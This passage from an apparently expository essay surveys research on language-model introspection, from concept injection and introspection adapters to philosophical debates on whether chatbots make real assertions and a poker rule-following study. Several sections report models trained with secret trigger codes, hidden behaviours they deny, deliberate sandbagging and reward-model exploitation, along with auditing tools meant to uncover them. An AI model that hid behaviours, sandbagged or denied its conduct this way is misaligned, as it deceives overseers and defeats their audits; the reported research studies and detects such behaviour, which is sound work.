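Lindsey cautions that the models usually failed, that he tried only a few prompts, and that models never encounter injected concepts in ordinary use. The network might also contain several narrow mechanisms instead of a general ability to inspect itself. The forced-word effect was strongest in an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, which supports this possibility.

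### Mostly apples

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials. At its best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 54% of the trials that produced a usable reply, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer.

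About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly detected the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "grief" for "sadness".

The right answers may have a different source from the "yes". An injected pattern pushes the whole reply towards its concept, so the word for that concept is likely to appear eventually. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones appeared after about 43 words on average at one of the later layers tested. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen noticed it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett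 and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

Even the 54% partly reflects a general tendency to agree with strange claims. With injections at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received a thought. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one of these, a strong injection led Qwen to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so some real detection seems to remain after allowing for this tendency.

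### How the "no" gives way

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B leads it to answer "yes". They found that the model answers "no" by default. Some components in its late layers, which they call gates, promote "no" and are most active when no concept has been injected. An injection activates hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it, each with a small effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others to things like interjections. Together they inhibit the gates, and once the gates' activity falls far enough, the model can answer "yes".

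To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity in trials with an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25% of the time. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When the researchers started the reply with "The thought is about" and had the model complete it, resetting the gates reduced its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that noticing and naming are largely separate.

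This is much better evidence of grounding than there was for Claude's report about carrying. The "yes" depends on an internal change, through a route that researchers can trace and interrupt. But the gates contribute only a yes or a no to the report, and don't identify what changed.

The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from a particular kind of training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers also released copies from earlier stages of training. The first copies reported injected thoughts whether or not there were any. These false alarms stopped after a stage called direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model was never trained to detect injections, and it is not clear why this stage helps.

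Some training also interferes with detection. Researchers can remove the pattern in a model's activations that leads it to refuse requests. Doing this to Gemma, with a weaker injection, raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model's statement that it notices nothing may reflect this training more than its activations.

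### An injected thought, or just something odd?

A self-report can also look introspective when the model could have worked out the answer from the text alone. In some experiments, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model labelled examples, and have it predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues repeated one of these experiments and found that a simple classifier did as well as the model when given only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

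Concept injection avoids this problem, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object, however, that in Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would get the same score. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

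Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both passed the original test with few false alarms. But when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called the prompt trick an injection. When they were also allowed to answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the first test and failed the second. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test is not enough to show introspection, but they accept that training could probably teach models to distinguish an injection from manipulated text.

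Some researchers want evidence that a model represents its own states as well as using them. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect injections reliably, and its report would depend directly on the internal change, but nobody would say it was examining itself.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, disagree that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They hold that a model that notices a change inside itself is introspecting if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Part of this dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. The prompt trick still matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model's reports, because the model's reply combines two claims. In those trials, "something is unusual" may be grounded, but "a researcher injected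 a thought" is false.

Zou and colleagues used a stricter task. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations at one of them or at none. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none", and only the first token of its reply counted. Three fairly small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right word in 54%, 44% and 66% of the trials with an injection, where picking at random would give 10%. The researchers had chosen the concepts behind these figures because the models located them well. Some arrangements also caused many false alarms. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

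The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers strongly influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine where it located the change. When the researchers combined the middle heads' output from one trial with the later heads' output from a second trial, in which a different word was altered, the model usually named the word altered in the second trial. When they made the later heads attend to the wrong word, the model most often named that word.

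So the report follows whatever these few heads pass on, whether it is right or wrong. This is a fairly complete causal account of a self-report, more complete than anyone has for most statements people make about their own minds. It explains how a model points to a place.

### Information that the model does not report

A model may fail to report something because it lacks the information or because it has the information but doesn't use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) test for both possibilities in OLMo 3 32B. They give the model a prompt with nine numbered sentences, alter the activations for one of them, and ask the model which sentence was altered. They also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the altered sentence from a weighted sum of the model's activations just before it answers.

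| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could identify the location, while the model did no better than chance, one in nine. By the end, the model had nearly caught up, without any of the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. This doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, whose model had to decide whether there was an injection at all, rather than locate one. Qwen3's reports about Macbeth's tastes also lagged behind its choices, but it had to learn those tastes, whereas here the researchers supplied the alteration.

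The location was also very easy to find, because the injected pattern was four times the size of a typical activation. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe could pick out the sentence 37% of the time. An alteration this large leaves a trace in later layers whether or not the network has learned anything. When Rubin and colleagues made the alteration a few layers later in the trained model, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so a poor score may reflect where the researchers intervened as much as what the model can report.

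Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on such a task does not imply that the model has wider access to its own computation. They also warn that the model may not use the same information as the probe, since a probe can find information in a network that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

### From a state to a procedure

In these injection experiments, the model has to report whether something is present, what it is, or where it is, but a rule describes how one thing leads to another. Suppose Claude could reliably detect every component active while it adds 36 and 59. It might report a rough total near 92 and a last digit of 5, but it would still have to work out that its answer depends on combining the two. The preference experiments come closer to testing whether a model can report this kind of relationship, because Macbeth's weights are a rule of this kind. Attribution similarity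 gives some evidence that reports of those weights can be grounded.

A direct test would alter the procedure itself and check whether the model's explanation changes to match. The addition circuit would be a good place to try this, because the researchers have already swapped one entry in its table for another. Doing this for 36 + 59 should produce an answer ending in 8, and they could then ask the model how it got that answer. If it still described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, its explanation would contradict its answer. If it reported that 6 and 9 gave 8, that would be the first sign that the explanation came from the process that did the addition.

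## Can networks be trained to describe themselves?

Ordinary training would not have corrected Claude's wrong account of carrying the 1. After a model has learned to predict text, developers reward it for good answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that this rewards accurate statements about the outside world, but not about the model itself. A grader can easily check the answer to a sum, but not the model's account of how it got there. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) adds that models never observe their own internal states during training, so they can learn only indirect associations between those states and words.

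Researchers can reward accurate self-description if they know the right answers. In early attempts, GPT-3 learned almost nothing from correct explanations of its sorting rules, but GPT-4o described its characters' tastes much better after practising on other characters. The right answers in both cases described behaviour, while more recent work also uses answers taken from inside the network.

### Explanations checked against the network

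In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions whose answers were already known from interpretability tools. Some questions were about features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed a feature into the model in place of a word and asked what the feature responds to. The correct answers came from a public collection of feature descriptions.

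Li and colleagues also asked the model to predict what would happen if some of its activations were replaced with those from another prompt. For example, if the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", would activations from "Rome is the capital of" change its answer, and to what? They also gave the model multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: B", and asked how its answer would change without the hint. In both cases, they found the correct prediction by making the change and running the model.

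| Question | Model trained to explain itself | Different model trained to explain it | Model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? (score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| What would this swap do? | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| What would removing the hint do? | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the model under study in the features test and Qwen3-8B in the other two, and each served as the outsider for the other. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it changed the answer in about half.

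The model's close relatives did as well on features as the model itself. The earlier Llama-3-8B and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions both scored 77. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a translation from the small model's activations to the large model's. So the advantage here seems to come from receiving activations in a familiar format, which relatives share. The hint questions are better evidence of privileged access, because both models saw only ordinary text and Qwen still led by 25 points. Li and colleagues did not try a close relative of Qwen on that test.

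A model also needed less data to explain itself than another model needed to explain it. With 0.8% of the available features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower. This matters because good descriptions of features are expensive to produce.

### Which model does the description fit?

In these experiments, the correct answers describe the original model, but training a copy to give those answers changes the copy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the trained copy describes the original or itself.

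Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for changing that behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted a little. On some questions, the original model would have changed its answer if a hint were removed, while the trained model would not. Where the two models differed, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better in 79% of cases with hints, 82% of cases about judging people's conduct in online stories, and 63% of cases about refusing requests. This happened even though every explanation in the training data described the original behaviour. When the model was trained without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better.

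Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's explanations with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism by copying activations from one question into another, at many places in the network. Copies that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation. The correlation across places was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanations are grounded, at least for this one kind of question. Guo and colleagues suspect that explanations become grounded only if the training explanations stay close to the model's current behaviour, but one of their experiments, which used different learning rates, counted against this idea.

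### From one kind of habit to many

A developer who fine-tunes a model may not know what it has learned, or which questions would reveal it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what has changed in them. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up its own topic, such as the NBA, when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these, then attached it to those 100 and asked "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. For a small Qwen model, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

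The adapter had learned only one kind of report, and it scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story instead of a topic. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret codes, the adapters failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models tried. A rule such as "Mention the NBA when the code starts with 432" has a condition and an action, and the method could recover only the action. The researchers suggest that the condition may be harder to recover because the model would have to work backwards from whatever detects the code.

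In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to more kinds of behaviour. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One mentioned tidal pools in any context, one added mistakes when asked to fix spelling, one always chose the cheapest home, and others played harmful or harmless roles. They made most of these models by instructing the original model to behave in a certain way, collecting its answers, and training a copy on them without the instruction. They also removed clues, for example by rewriting answers that mentioned the rule they followed.

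Each of these models is the original, M, plus its own behaviour adapter, Δᵢ. The introspection adapter, A, is a single further adapter that has to work with all of them. At each step, the training program picks a model, attaches A, asks a general question x, such as whether the model does anything unusual, and looks up the correct description y. It then adjusts only A, to reduce

loss = −average of log P(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

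The loss is low when the combined model gives the correct description a high probability. Suppose that there are 500 models, each with one fixed description, and that the question is always the same. If A did not use the behaviour adapters, the best it could do would be to give every description a probability of 1/500, for a loss of −log(1/500) ≈ 6.2. If the combined model gave the correct description a probability of 0.9 each time, the loss would be about 0.1. Since the question and A are the same for every model, the loss can be this low only if the output depends on Δᵢ.

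This stage raises the probability of correct descriptions, but plausible wrong ones may remain likely too. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added direct preference optimization, the same method that seemed to stop OLMo's false alarms about injected thoughts. They held back 10% of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on those models, and had another language model score them from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. For each pair, the standard loss is

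loss = −log σ(β × (g₊ − g₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here g₊ is the change in the log-probability of the better report since this stage began, g₋ is the same change for the worse report, and β sets the strength of the training. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.69. Suppose the true report "I add mistakes when asked to fix spelling" becomes twice as likely and the invented report "I mention tidal pools" becomes half as likely. Then g₊ − g₋ = log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss also falls if the invented report becomes less likely while the probability of the true one stays the same.

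### What the adapters found

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and to deny them. An AI agent questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. That lead is modest and allowing ten guesses is generous, but the test is hard because the models had learned to deny their behaviour. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once.

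Adapters worked better in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports about unfamiliar behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4% in the 14-billion-weight model. On AuditBench, however, that model improved only from 1.9% to 10.0%, with no further gain after five categories.

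Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model with 52 related habits. Its makers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Asked 100 general questions, the model named 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores. That goal unites the 52 habits, and someone who knew it could predict habits that were not on the list. Training had rewarded the adapter for naming one behaviour per model, so it had no practice in finding what several behaviours have in common.

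The adapter was also weaker on behaviours that the original model already had. The researchers started from an AuditBench model with a hidden habit, made further fine-tuned versions of it, and trained an adapter to report only the new behaviours. They then attached this adapter to the starting model. It reported the old habit in 8% of answers for one such model and 10% for another. When they introduced the same habits after training the adapter, the rates were 22% to 26%. Neither model ever reported its habit without an adapter, so even 8% is an improvement. But the method mostly detects what has changed, and many of the habits people would like to ask about have been in the model from the start.

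Another limitation is that researchers had deliberately trained most of the behaviours into the models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests than the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report these side effects. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of harm, and worked better when they received the original model's activations and the changes due to fine-tuning separately.

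### What false reports cost

When a model has none of the behaviours in an adapter's training set, the adapter often makes it report one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues call this a major limitation. In one of their tests, they attached an adapter to two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests. These models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but other misaligned models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

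Suppose that one model in 100 sandbags and that an auditor asks each of 10,000 models one question. Of the 100 sandbaggers, 33 will report it, but about 1,564 of the 9,900 others will falsely report it too, so only about 2% of the reports will be true. The auditor could do better by asking each model many questions and looking for an unusually high rate, but would need to know how much the rate varies among models that don't sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues had only a limited set of such models for comparison.

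In other cases, repeating the question would not help. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The share of answers that reported the behaviour ranged from 100% for some versions to zero for others. Where the adapter failed, over 95% of the answers described a wrong behaviour. An auditor who treated that consistency as a sign of confidence would investigate a problem that did not exist and might stop looking for the real one.

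Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model from its fine-tuning data. They compare the model's activations on that data with its activations on ordinary prompts, and train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. This alone can make a model show the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, a model that has learned to switch to French may reply in French. So they add a term to the loss that favours describing a behaviour in English over acting it out. Their adapters detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports. But each model needs its own adapter, and the auditor needs the training data, which outsiders often don't have.

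### Reporting activity as it happens

Researchers can also train a model to report what is happening inside it at a given moment. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) did this in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, using concept injection in small Llama models. They first found that asking a model whether it detected an injected thought didn't show whether it had, because in the 8-billion-weight model the injection raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore applied the injection to one of ten sentences and trained the models to identify which one.

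Training raised the smallest model's average accuracy across many layers and injection strengths from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 10%. The larger models gained less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion weights and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to a new task, deciding which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 100% at the best combination of layer and strengths, so the ability may carry over only under some conditions.

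Geiping wanted models to report states that occur in normal use. The main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Geiping asked questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The training program can record the router's choice, but the text doesn't reveal it, and a random guess among 256 experts would almost always be wrong. Geiping calls the ability to report such states proprioception, after people's sense of where their limbs are.

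Training changes the router's choices, so stored answers would soon be out of date. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the network that the training step used. The models learned to answer most kinds of question, but not questions about how much of the routing weight the leading expert received. They could also answer questions about the routing that produced their earlier answers about routing. When training had changed the router's choice, the models mostly reported the new choice.

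A model might still answer correctly without reading its router by learning which expert usually handles "cat" in a given context. To discourage this, Geiping gave less weight to examples where the most common expert for the word was the right answer. Near-ties are a stricter test because tiny rounding errors can decide which of two almost level experts wins, even when the text is the same. The models named one of the two but could only guess which had won. But when Geiping forced the router to use a different expert, the models still reported the change more often than chance, except when the top choice was replaced by a random expert. They may be reading some internal information, but not precisely enough to detect rounding errors.

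### Whose report is it?

A trained report that begins with "I" is not necessarily a self-report. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle read that model's activations and identified both the game and the word. This was the oracle's report, not the first model's own. It may not even have described the first model's state, because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns, an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

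An introspection adapter looks more like part of the model it describes, but its makers can detach it, and Geiping classes it as separate. Where the weights are stored can't settle whether it is separate, because a developer could permanently merge the adapter into the model's weights and the combined network would give the same answers. It is more useful to ask how much of the self-description the adapter supplies.

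Shenoy and colleagues found that in Qwen3-14B, a very small adapter (rank-1, in a single layer) did 69% as well as a full-sized one. Even shifting one layer's activations by the same amount for every model and every question more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A shift that is the same for every model cannot contain a description of each one, so the information that distinguishes the models must come from the models themselves. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an existing ability, though they do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense. The full adapter also seems to add some content of its own, since the false reports tend to repeat behaviours from its training set.

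*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes a setup between these two. Its "observer" shares the assistant's weights and the activations from the conversation, but answers in a separate role and in the third person. The researchers trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do and to explain what it had done, then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. The scores below give the chance that a case of misbehaviour gets a higher rating than an innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5.

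| Source of the judgement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, in the first person | 0.877 |
| Outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant without this training | 0.776 |
| Two outside models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that sharing weights helps. But those two models did much worse than a different outside model without the training, so the training may not have suited them. The lead over 0.828 is a safer measure of the advantage, and it is much smaller. The researchers leave open whether the observer is introspecting or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

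Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system suggests also testing whether the rest of the network can use the report. The observer's answers never enter the assistant's side of the conversation, so the assistant cannot act on them. Likewise, when an auditor detaches an introspection adapter, the model goes back to denying its behaviour. By this test, neither report is yet the system's own. Training the observer may still affect the assistant, whose own answers about its conduct improved from 0.776 to 0.892 afterwards, though the researchers could not determine why. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the same weights learned to give the explanations and continued to produce the behaviour, so those explanations are the best candidate so far for a trained report that is the model's own.

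Training of this kind can also change the behaviour instead of the description. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a self-explanation as faithful when a model's description of its behaviour in one context matches what it does in another. If a model states that it refuses requests to write discriminatory text and then writes some, training can make the two agree by correcting the description or by making the model refuse.

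## Are models bound by the rules they state?

When a model's statements conflict with its behaviour, its developers decide which to correct. The English teacher had to decide for herself, because her student held her to what she had said. Philosophers with views of rules similar to Brandom's disagree about whether a language model could ever be in her position. Researchers have also begun to test how well models keep the rules and promises they state.

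### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

A program that captions pictures of tigers with "there is a tiger" conforms to a norm for using the word "tiger". Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, argues that human speakers also take part in such norms, because they treat them as reasons they can offer, ask for and dispute. If a friend objects that the animal is a leopard, since tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, the speaker can look again or insist that she saw stripes. She can also dispute the norm itself by asking who says people ought to talk this way. In 1893 such a dispute reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled that tomatoes count as vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit.

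Schlangen considers whether a program that never made mistakes would need to do any of this. The question, Schlangen replies, assumes a single correct set of norms, which a large enough collection of labelled examples would contain. A category like "weed" probably has no such set, and people have to work out between them what counts as a weed.

Schlangen wrote in 2022 about systems such as GPT-3, which mostly continued text. Current chatbots will explain why they chose a word, defend the choice, and often withdraw it when a user objects, so they do at least some of what Schlangen found missing. But these improvements do not affect Schlangen's other argument, that a system cannot suffer the consequences of a broken commitment, so whoever deploys it must answer for what it says.

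### Real assertions or simulated ones?

Some philosophers think that the chatbot only imitates defending its word. Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on the paper "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", accepts that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. Sambrotta and the paper both deny that this makes chatbots participants in the "space of reasons", Sellars's name for the practice of justifying what one says. On their view, the norms a model learns in training are about which words tend to follow which, not about which claims follow from which. Human feedback corrects the model's output, but the people who give it do not treat the model as having made a commitment, whereas parents do treat a child that way.

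The paper considers three other accounts of what a chatbot does when it appears to assert something. It might speak on somebody's behalf, like a press officer, but usually no identifiable person stands behind the content. It might make incomplete assertions, like a toddler, but the paper holds that models have learned the wrong kind of norm, not just part of the right kind. Or users might be playing make-believe by treating the output as a person's words. The paper finds this last idea helpful and concludes that chatbots simulate assertion. Sambrotta proposes calling the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no agent has committed to anything.

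The argument about word statistics is the weaker part of this case. A training objective does not determine what a network learns to meet it. Claude learned to add because adding helped it to predict digits, and a network that predicts the next line of an argument might likewise have to learn what follows from what. The argument about commitment is stronger, but it depends as much on how people treat models as on what models are like, and people could start to treat them differently. The press-officer account also works better than the paper suggests for a chatbot on a company's website, since customers know exactly whom to hold responsible.

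Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply a stricter standard, under which only a moral agent can give reasons. They draw on Brandom to argue that asserting something is an action for which others can hold the speaker responsible. Since almost everyone who has considered the matter denies that machines are moral agents, Sparrow et al. conclude that a machine's output cannot be testimony. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, reaches the related conclusion that knowledge lies mainly in the human practice that trains, checks and corrects the network.

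### Can training supply the norms?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that human feedback does more than Sambrotta allows. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choices train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores, and further training moves the language model towards answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa regard a bad score as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and hold that what counts as correct for the model comes from a practice it shares with people.

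Salis distinguishes sanctions that only condition behaviour, as a blow from a stick does, from sanctions that change what others think someone is entitled to claim. A low score from a human rater is the first kind. The rater does not ask the model to defend its answer, and the model cannot contest the score. Sellars's child is in much the same position before she understands the rule for "red". So human feedback can explain how a community's norms shape a model's behaviour and make it pattern-governed, but the model needs something more to become a party to those norms.

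Sellars's child eventually starts to correct other people. Arai and Tsugawa point out that developers also train models on feedback from other models, with no person present, so models already do some of the correcting. But they admit it is unclear on what grounds a language model would count as a rational agent in Brandom's sense. They also see a mismatch between his theory, which starts from whole claims, and networks, which process continuous quantities.

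*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) defends a simpler condition, that an AI system counts as a participant if it can play the game of offering reasons and asking others for theirs. Marchettoni holds that the extreme complexity of a system's network does not exclude it. That seems right, since the student did not need to inspect the teacher's brain before he challenged her rule. Marchettoni adds that accepting such systems would reopen the debate about how transparent algorithms have to be. But whether a system meets the condition depends largely on what counts as playing the game.

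### One answer under challenge

Muhammad tried to find out by playing the student's part with Claude Sonnet (*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, 2026). In November 2025 he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions give isolated people "genuine comfort", and that governments should respond to the risks with regulation instead of a ban.

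Muhammad then asked Claude whether its view would change if it used harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed the concerns were serious but said they only strengthened the case for regulation, as with social media. Muhammad objects that people choose less freely if companies design a product to exploit their loneliness. Claude had relied on free choice in its first answer, and it neither revised that point nor explained why exploitation should lead to regulation rather than a ban.

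Finally, Muhammad asked Claude to suppose long-term studies showed that AI companions worsen mental health. Claude said this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread. It did not say that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude could describe what a revision would involve without making one.

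This is a little unfair to Claude, because the studies were imaginary. Somebody who gave up a real belief because of a made-up study would reason worse than somebody who said "if the data showed that, I would have to reconsider". The harsher vocabulary is a better test, though one could reasonably reply that it adds no new facts. Muhammad also accepts that many people would have answered as Claude did, but he says that others can later remind a person of what she said and hold her to the revision, whereas nothing comparable binds Claude. Three prompts in one conversation cannot show whether he is right.

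If Claude had plainly withdrawn its claim, it would have met Marchettoni's condition, at least on that occasion. Muhammad would want to know whether the withdrawal still held the following week, and Schlangen would ask who would bear the consequences if it did not. Sambrotta would doubt that anyone had withdrawn anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and Sambrotta's doubt is probably of that kind. Researchers can measure whether a model sticks to what it has said.

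### The right rule and the wrong decision

If a poker pot holds 50 chips and a player must pay 10 to call (match the current bet), the "pot odds" are 10 / (50 + 10) ≈ 0.167. Calling makes money on average if the player's chance of winning, or "equity", is higher than that.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and write down their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision before each action. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, so it should have raised with any equity above 0.217. It restated the rule correctly but decided to call, because its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

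Wang compared the decisions with those of a reference program that estimated equity by simulating each hand 500 times. Haiku departed from the reference in 38% of its decisions. Wang could classify 653 of these errors, along with 466 made by a second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of equity | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Reasonable inputs and the right rule, but a decision that broke it | 33.4% | 8.4% |
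| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Errors of the middle kind made up 11.3% of all decisions, right or wrong, for Haiku and 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so both models usually did better than the 33.4% figure might suggest. Still, Haiku broke a rule it had just written down in at least one decision in nine, whereas GPT-4 labelled about 96% of objects in line with the rules it had just stated. One difference is that GPT-4 came up with its own rules, while Wang's prompt supplied the rule and told the models to copy it out.

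In all but one of its 218 errors of this kind, Haiku was too cautious. The direction alone proves little, because if the rule told Haiku to raise in most hands, most departures from it would have to be cautious. But Haiku's equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so arithmetic errors are an unlikely cause. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the hand, the share of decisions with such errors fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

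Haiku may have been right to decide against Wang's rule, which is only a rough guide. Good players do sometimes call with a middling hand against several opponents, and knowing when a maxim doesn't fit is part of the know-how that Ryle's weak chess player lacked. But a player who considers a rule binding and thinks it wrong for this hand has to change the rule, as the teacher did when she added "usually". Haiku decided against the rule without changing it.

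Both models were much more reliable in the last step, where their actions contradicted their stated decisions only 0.7% and 1.4% of the time. An earlier method put Haiku's figure at 26% because it searched the model's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and often picked up options the model had considered and rejected.

### Agreeing to one thing and doing another

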